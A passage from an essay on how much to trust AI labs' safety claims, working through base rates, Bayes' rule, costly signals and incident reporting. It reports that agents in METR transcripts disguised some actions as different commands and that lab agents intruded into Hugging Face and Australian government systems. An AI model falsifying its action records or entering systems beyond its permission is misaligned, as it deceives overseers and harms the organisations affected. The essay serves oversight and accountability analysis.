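A lab also decides which of the incidents it finds are worth reporting. OpenAI said that its agents' activity at a fourth Australian body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access." That judgment may be sensible, but outsiders can't check the cases a lab has excluded unless the lab describes them.

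Even a thorough search can miss things if the records are unreliable. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the examples it saw were small. But investigators rely on these transcripts to reconstruct what agents did, and they can count only the alterations they detect.

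Victims can't be relied on to notice intrusions either. Hugging Face used AI to sort through its security data and detected its intruder within days, but the Australian government's systems did not detect theirs. Albanese said investigators would examine why.

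## How far should the record of other companies lower trust in AI labs?

No official record contradicts most of what AI labs have said about themselves. This may be because the labs are honest, or because outsiders have had too little information to detect false claims. Judging which is more likely requires estimating how often companies' claims are false and how often the false ones are discovered.

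### How much does a clean record prove?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a claim after seeing evidence. The revision is large if the evidence is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and small if it is about equally likely either way. Here the evidence is that nobody has contradicted the claim.

Suppose companies make 1,000 claims, 10 percent of them are false, and outsiders expose a third of the false ones. These numbers are only illustrations, borrowed from the study of fraud after Arthur Andersen's collapse, which counted companies rather than claims. Of the 100 false claims, outsiders expose about 33 and miss 67. Together with the 900 true claims, that leaves 967 that nobody has contradicted, and 67 ÷ 967, or about 6.9 percent, are false. In general, if f is the share of claims that are false and d is the detection rate,

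chance that an uncontradicted claim is false = f(1 − d) ÷ [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)].

The formula assumes that nobody wrongly contradicts a true claim.

If 100 of 1,000 claims are false and outsiders expose only 5 percent of the false ones, then 95 of the remaining 995 claims are false, or about 9.5 percent. A reader who started at 10 percent has learned almost nothing from the fact that no one has exposed a claim as false.

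The second calculation probably fits AI labs better, because few official records about them are public. False claims also take time to expose. In Apple's case it took 15 months, even with a judge who could demand internal documents, and labs' claims from last summer are not yet that old.

When detection is this rare, the answer depends almost entirely on the starting figure. With a detection rate of 5 percent, a reader who starts at 3 percent ends at 2.9 percent, and one who starts at 30 percent ends at 29 percent.

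### One claim and twenty claims

A lab's safety report on a new model makes many claims. Suppose it makes 20, each with a 2 percent chance of being false, and that the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

A reader can therefore be right to believe each sentence and still expect one such report in three to contain a false one.

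The claims in a report are probably not independent, however. The same team often writes several of them from the same test data, so one faulty test can make five claims false. Some labs are also more honest and careful than others. Suppose one lab in ten gets 20 percent of its claims wrong and the other nine never make a mistake. The average error rate is still 2 percent, but only about 10 percent of the reports contain a false claim.

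In this second example, one false claim shows that the lab is the careless one, so the reader should expect about four of its other 19 claims to be false too. If the claims were independent, one false claim would be no evidence about the others. Real labs are presumably somewhere in between, so a contradicted claim should lower trust in the lab's other claims, especially those from the same team or the same data.

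### Which companies do AI labs resemble?

The starting figure comes from a reference class, and there are reasonable arguments for choosing a more suspicious one or a more trusting one.

Competition is a reason to trust AI labs less, because a lab that admits a serious flaw may have to delay a model while its rivals release theirs. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that developers will cut more corners on safety if they can't show one another that they are behaving well. This argument is about conduct rather than public claims, but a lab that has cut corners also has more to hide.

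Outsiders can also see less of an AI lab's work than they could of Zoom's encryption. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products, and labs can influence the timing, scope and publication of deeper ones. Claims about unreleased models are the hardest to check, because outsiders can't run the models.

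However, some labs have started to give evaluators access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and it cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't simply publish all the relevant information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

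Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

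Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are also a weakness, though they haven't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company's February argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. But outsiders can't know which criticisms METR decided not to make.

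Even a fully independent evaluator can't yet rule out significant deception by an AI lab. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and auditors can rule it out only at the highest. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest.

Employees who speak out, as Jan Leike did about OpenAI's computing power, also raise the detection rate. California now protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities. Liability for securities filings gives labs another reason to be accurate. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Under its safety framework, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.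 Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

On November 10, Anthropic amended the S-1 to state that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. The change took about a week, whereas Facebook kept warning investors about a risk for more than two years after it had materialized. But METR had published its assessment in the meantime, so legal liability may not have prompted the new wording.

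The right reference class depends on the claim. Large listed companies are a fair comparison when investors can sue over a claim or embedded evaluators can examine it. A higher starting figure makes more sense for a claim about an unreleased model at a lab that admits no evaluators. A reader who can't decide can do the calculation with both figures. If a hospital would use a model when the chance of a false safety claim is 3 percent but not when it is 30 percent, it needs better evidence about that claim. If its decision would be the same at both figures, it doesn't need to choose between the classes.

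### Are base rates unfair to honest labs?

An honest lab could object that Facebook's and Uber's conduct is no reason to distrust it. This is a good objection to taking the failure rate from famous scandals, because that would make almost any company look dishonest. It also applies to punishing anyone on the basis of a rate, since a court needs evidence about a particular lab before fining it.

A customer or legislator has to decide how far to rely on a company's statement before there is evidence to check it against. Assuming that every unfamiliar company tells the truth sets the base rate of false statements at zero, which the record of other companies doesn't support. Starting at 10 percent instead still leaves the reader more than 90 percent confident in an uncontradicted claim. That is enough confidence for most purposes, but not for deciding that a dangerous system needs no further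 checks.

Evidence about a particular lab should also count for more than the base rate. But a dishonest lab can publish the same reassuring sentences as an honest one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people can't credibly convey private information when their listeners know they have a reason to misrepresent it. To be believed, an honest lab needs to do something that a dishonest one would lose too much by copying.

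CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political support if the sender backs down. Giving evaluators the right to publish criticism is such a signal, because a lab with a lot to hide would risk more by granting it. Some honest labs will still be unable to send this signal, since a small lab may not have the staff to support an evaluation.

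*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) provides a useful test of a signal, which is how hard it would be to send without doing what it stands for. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests of its hacking ability, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI promised to slow its development of models while it overhauled its research systems, X-Risk Daily reported. A real pause loses a lab time and revenue. But outsiders couldn't see which parts OpenAI had paused or for how long, and the company released Astra in September. The announcement alone is therefore a fairly weak signal.

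### What to make of silence

In theory, companies would disclose nearly everything voluntarily. Suppose five labs each have a different safety score, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and customers assume that a silent lab is average, a 3. The labs with a 4 and a 5 publish their scores. Customers then realize that the silent labs average only 2, so the lab with a 3 publishes as well. The lab with a 2 follows for the same reason, and only the worst lab has any reason to stay silent.

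In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player knew a piece of information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players who had to guess the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of AI safety reports rarely get such feedback, so they should probably be more suspicious of a missing result than they are inclined to be.

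Unlike the players in the game, AI labs have legitimate secrets. One way to judge whether secrecy explains an omission is to check what the lab and its competitors have published before. A lab that reported a certain test for its last four models and omits it for the fifth probably isn't withholding it to protect a secret. Secrecy is a good explanation for omitting details of how a lab guards its model weights if no other lab publishes them either.

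### Why the type of claim matters more than the company

A company's reliability can vary with the subject of its claims. The New Mexico jury that judged 26 of Facebook's statements deceptive was not persuaded that the company had lied about removing harmful content. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face was right about who had carried out the attack but misleading about who had discovered it. Because a single score for each company would hide these differences, the table ranks four common types of claim from most to least trustworthy.

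| Type of claim | Example | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission against interest | Anthropic's filters had not run on contractors' chats for 11 months | Believe what the company concedes, but don't assume it has conceded everything |
| Dated, measurable commitment | A lab will publish test results by the day of release | Give it moderate trust until the deadline, then check |
| Denial under accusation | Apple had never found malicious chips in its servers | Trust it only as far as it contains details that others could refute |
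| Vague assurance | Meta works hard to keep young people safe | Treat it as almost no information |

A company's admissions of fault are its most credible claims because it has little reason to invent a fault. But it may admit a small one to distract from a larger one. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading its August report, but only on the assumption that the company had not silently left out the worst.

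Outsiders can more easily tell when a company has broken a commitment with a date and a number than when it has broken a vague one, though the specific commitment is no more likely to be sincere. The date and number have to refer to something outsiders can observe. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power was hard to check because outsiders couldn't see how the company used that power.

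Innocent and guilty companies both commonly deny accusations. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) examined 351 reports by investors who had bet that a company's share price would fall and then published accusations against it. Companies publicly denied the accusations in 28 percent of cases, and none simply admitted that they were true. Stock exchanges later delisted 26 percent of the companies that issued denials and 25 percent of all the accused companies, so by that measure a denial was worthless as evidence. Delisting is a rough measure, though, since a company can fail for reasons unrelated to the accusation. Companies that denied the charges were somewhat less likely to face an SEC accounting enforcement release later, at 3 percent against 6 percent overall, but that 3 percent is only about three companies.

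In 2019, General Electric rebutted a report that accused it of accounting fraud, and its share price recovered. The following year it agreed to pay $200 million to settle an SEC case on related issues.

Brendel and Ryans found that an internal investigation was a worse sign than a denial. Of the companies that hired outside lawyers to investigate, only about 14 in all, 29 percent later faced SEC enforcement and half lost their stock exchange listing. The investigations didn't cause these outcomes. Boards tend to pay for one when an accusation looks serious, and lawyer-client privilege lets them keep the results secret. When an AI lab announces that a law firm will look into a complaint, readers should wait to see whether the lab publishes the findings.

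Vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" deserve the least weight. They are rarely false because, unlike a denial of a particular fact, they are compatible with almost any conduct.

### Three typical statements from AI labs

When an AI lab says the risk of catastrophe from its current models is low, it is making a judgment that time does little to test. A year without a catastrophe would be 99 percent likely if the true risk were 1 percent a year, and still 95 percent likely if it were 5 percent. Courts and customs records are unlikely to help either, so readers have to depend mainly on evaluators who have seen the evidence.

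Their agreement should raise trust, particularly if they have criticized the lab before, as METR had when it accepted Anthropic's low rating for its July models. Trust should fall if the rating depended on a safeguard that wasn't working. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its bioweapon filters, it retroactively made its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons less favorable, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had published the earlier rating in February, apparently without noticing that the filters were still off for contractors. Ai.rud.is also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further progress. A low rating based on such tests deserves less confidence.

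A statement such as "We will test every new model for dangerous abilities before we release it" may be a binding commitment or only a plan, and that is the first thing to check. *AI companies commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that labs separate the two and show that they are keeping their commitments. The most useful promises also specify what follows from a bad result. Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) describes commitments that require a lab to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on the condition.

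Dates are the best public evidence of whether a lab kept a promise to test a model, because anyone can compare the safety report's date with the model's release date. Trust should rise if the report names the version tested and an outside evaluator confirms it had enough time to evaluate that version. Trust should fall if the lab tested an earlier version, published the report late or rewrote the promise shortly before the release. Employees and the state's attorney general are the most likely to discover that a lab skipped a test it claims to have run. A lab that keeps the promise may still have used the model internally for months before releasing it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, which is a good reason to follow Brundage and colleagues' advice that audits should cover internal use.

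Readers should trust what a lab admits in its first incident report, but put much less trust in the limits it places on the damage. For example, a lab may report that one of its agents entered another organization's system, and that it has found no evidence that the agent took personal data. The lab may have searched complete logs, or it may have hardly begun to look. The victim is usually the best source to ask, since it has its own logs and little reason to protect the lab.

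A lab's incident report is more credible if the lab gives the dates of the incident, its discovery and the notice to the victim, and says what it doesn't yet know. Later additions shouldn't lower trust much by themselves, but trust should fall sharply if the lab left out an important fact it already knew, or added the fact only after reporters had found it. Most readers can wait a few weeks for a fuller account, but a customer who has to decide today whether to replace its passwords should assume the incident is larger than the lab has reported.
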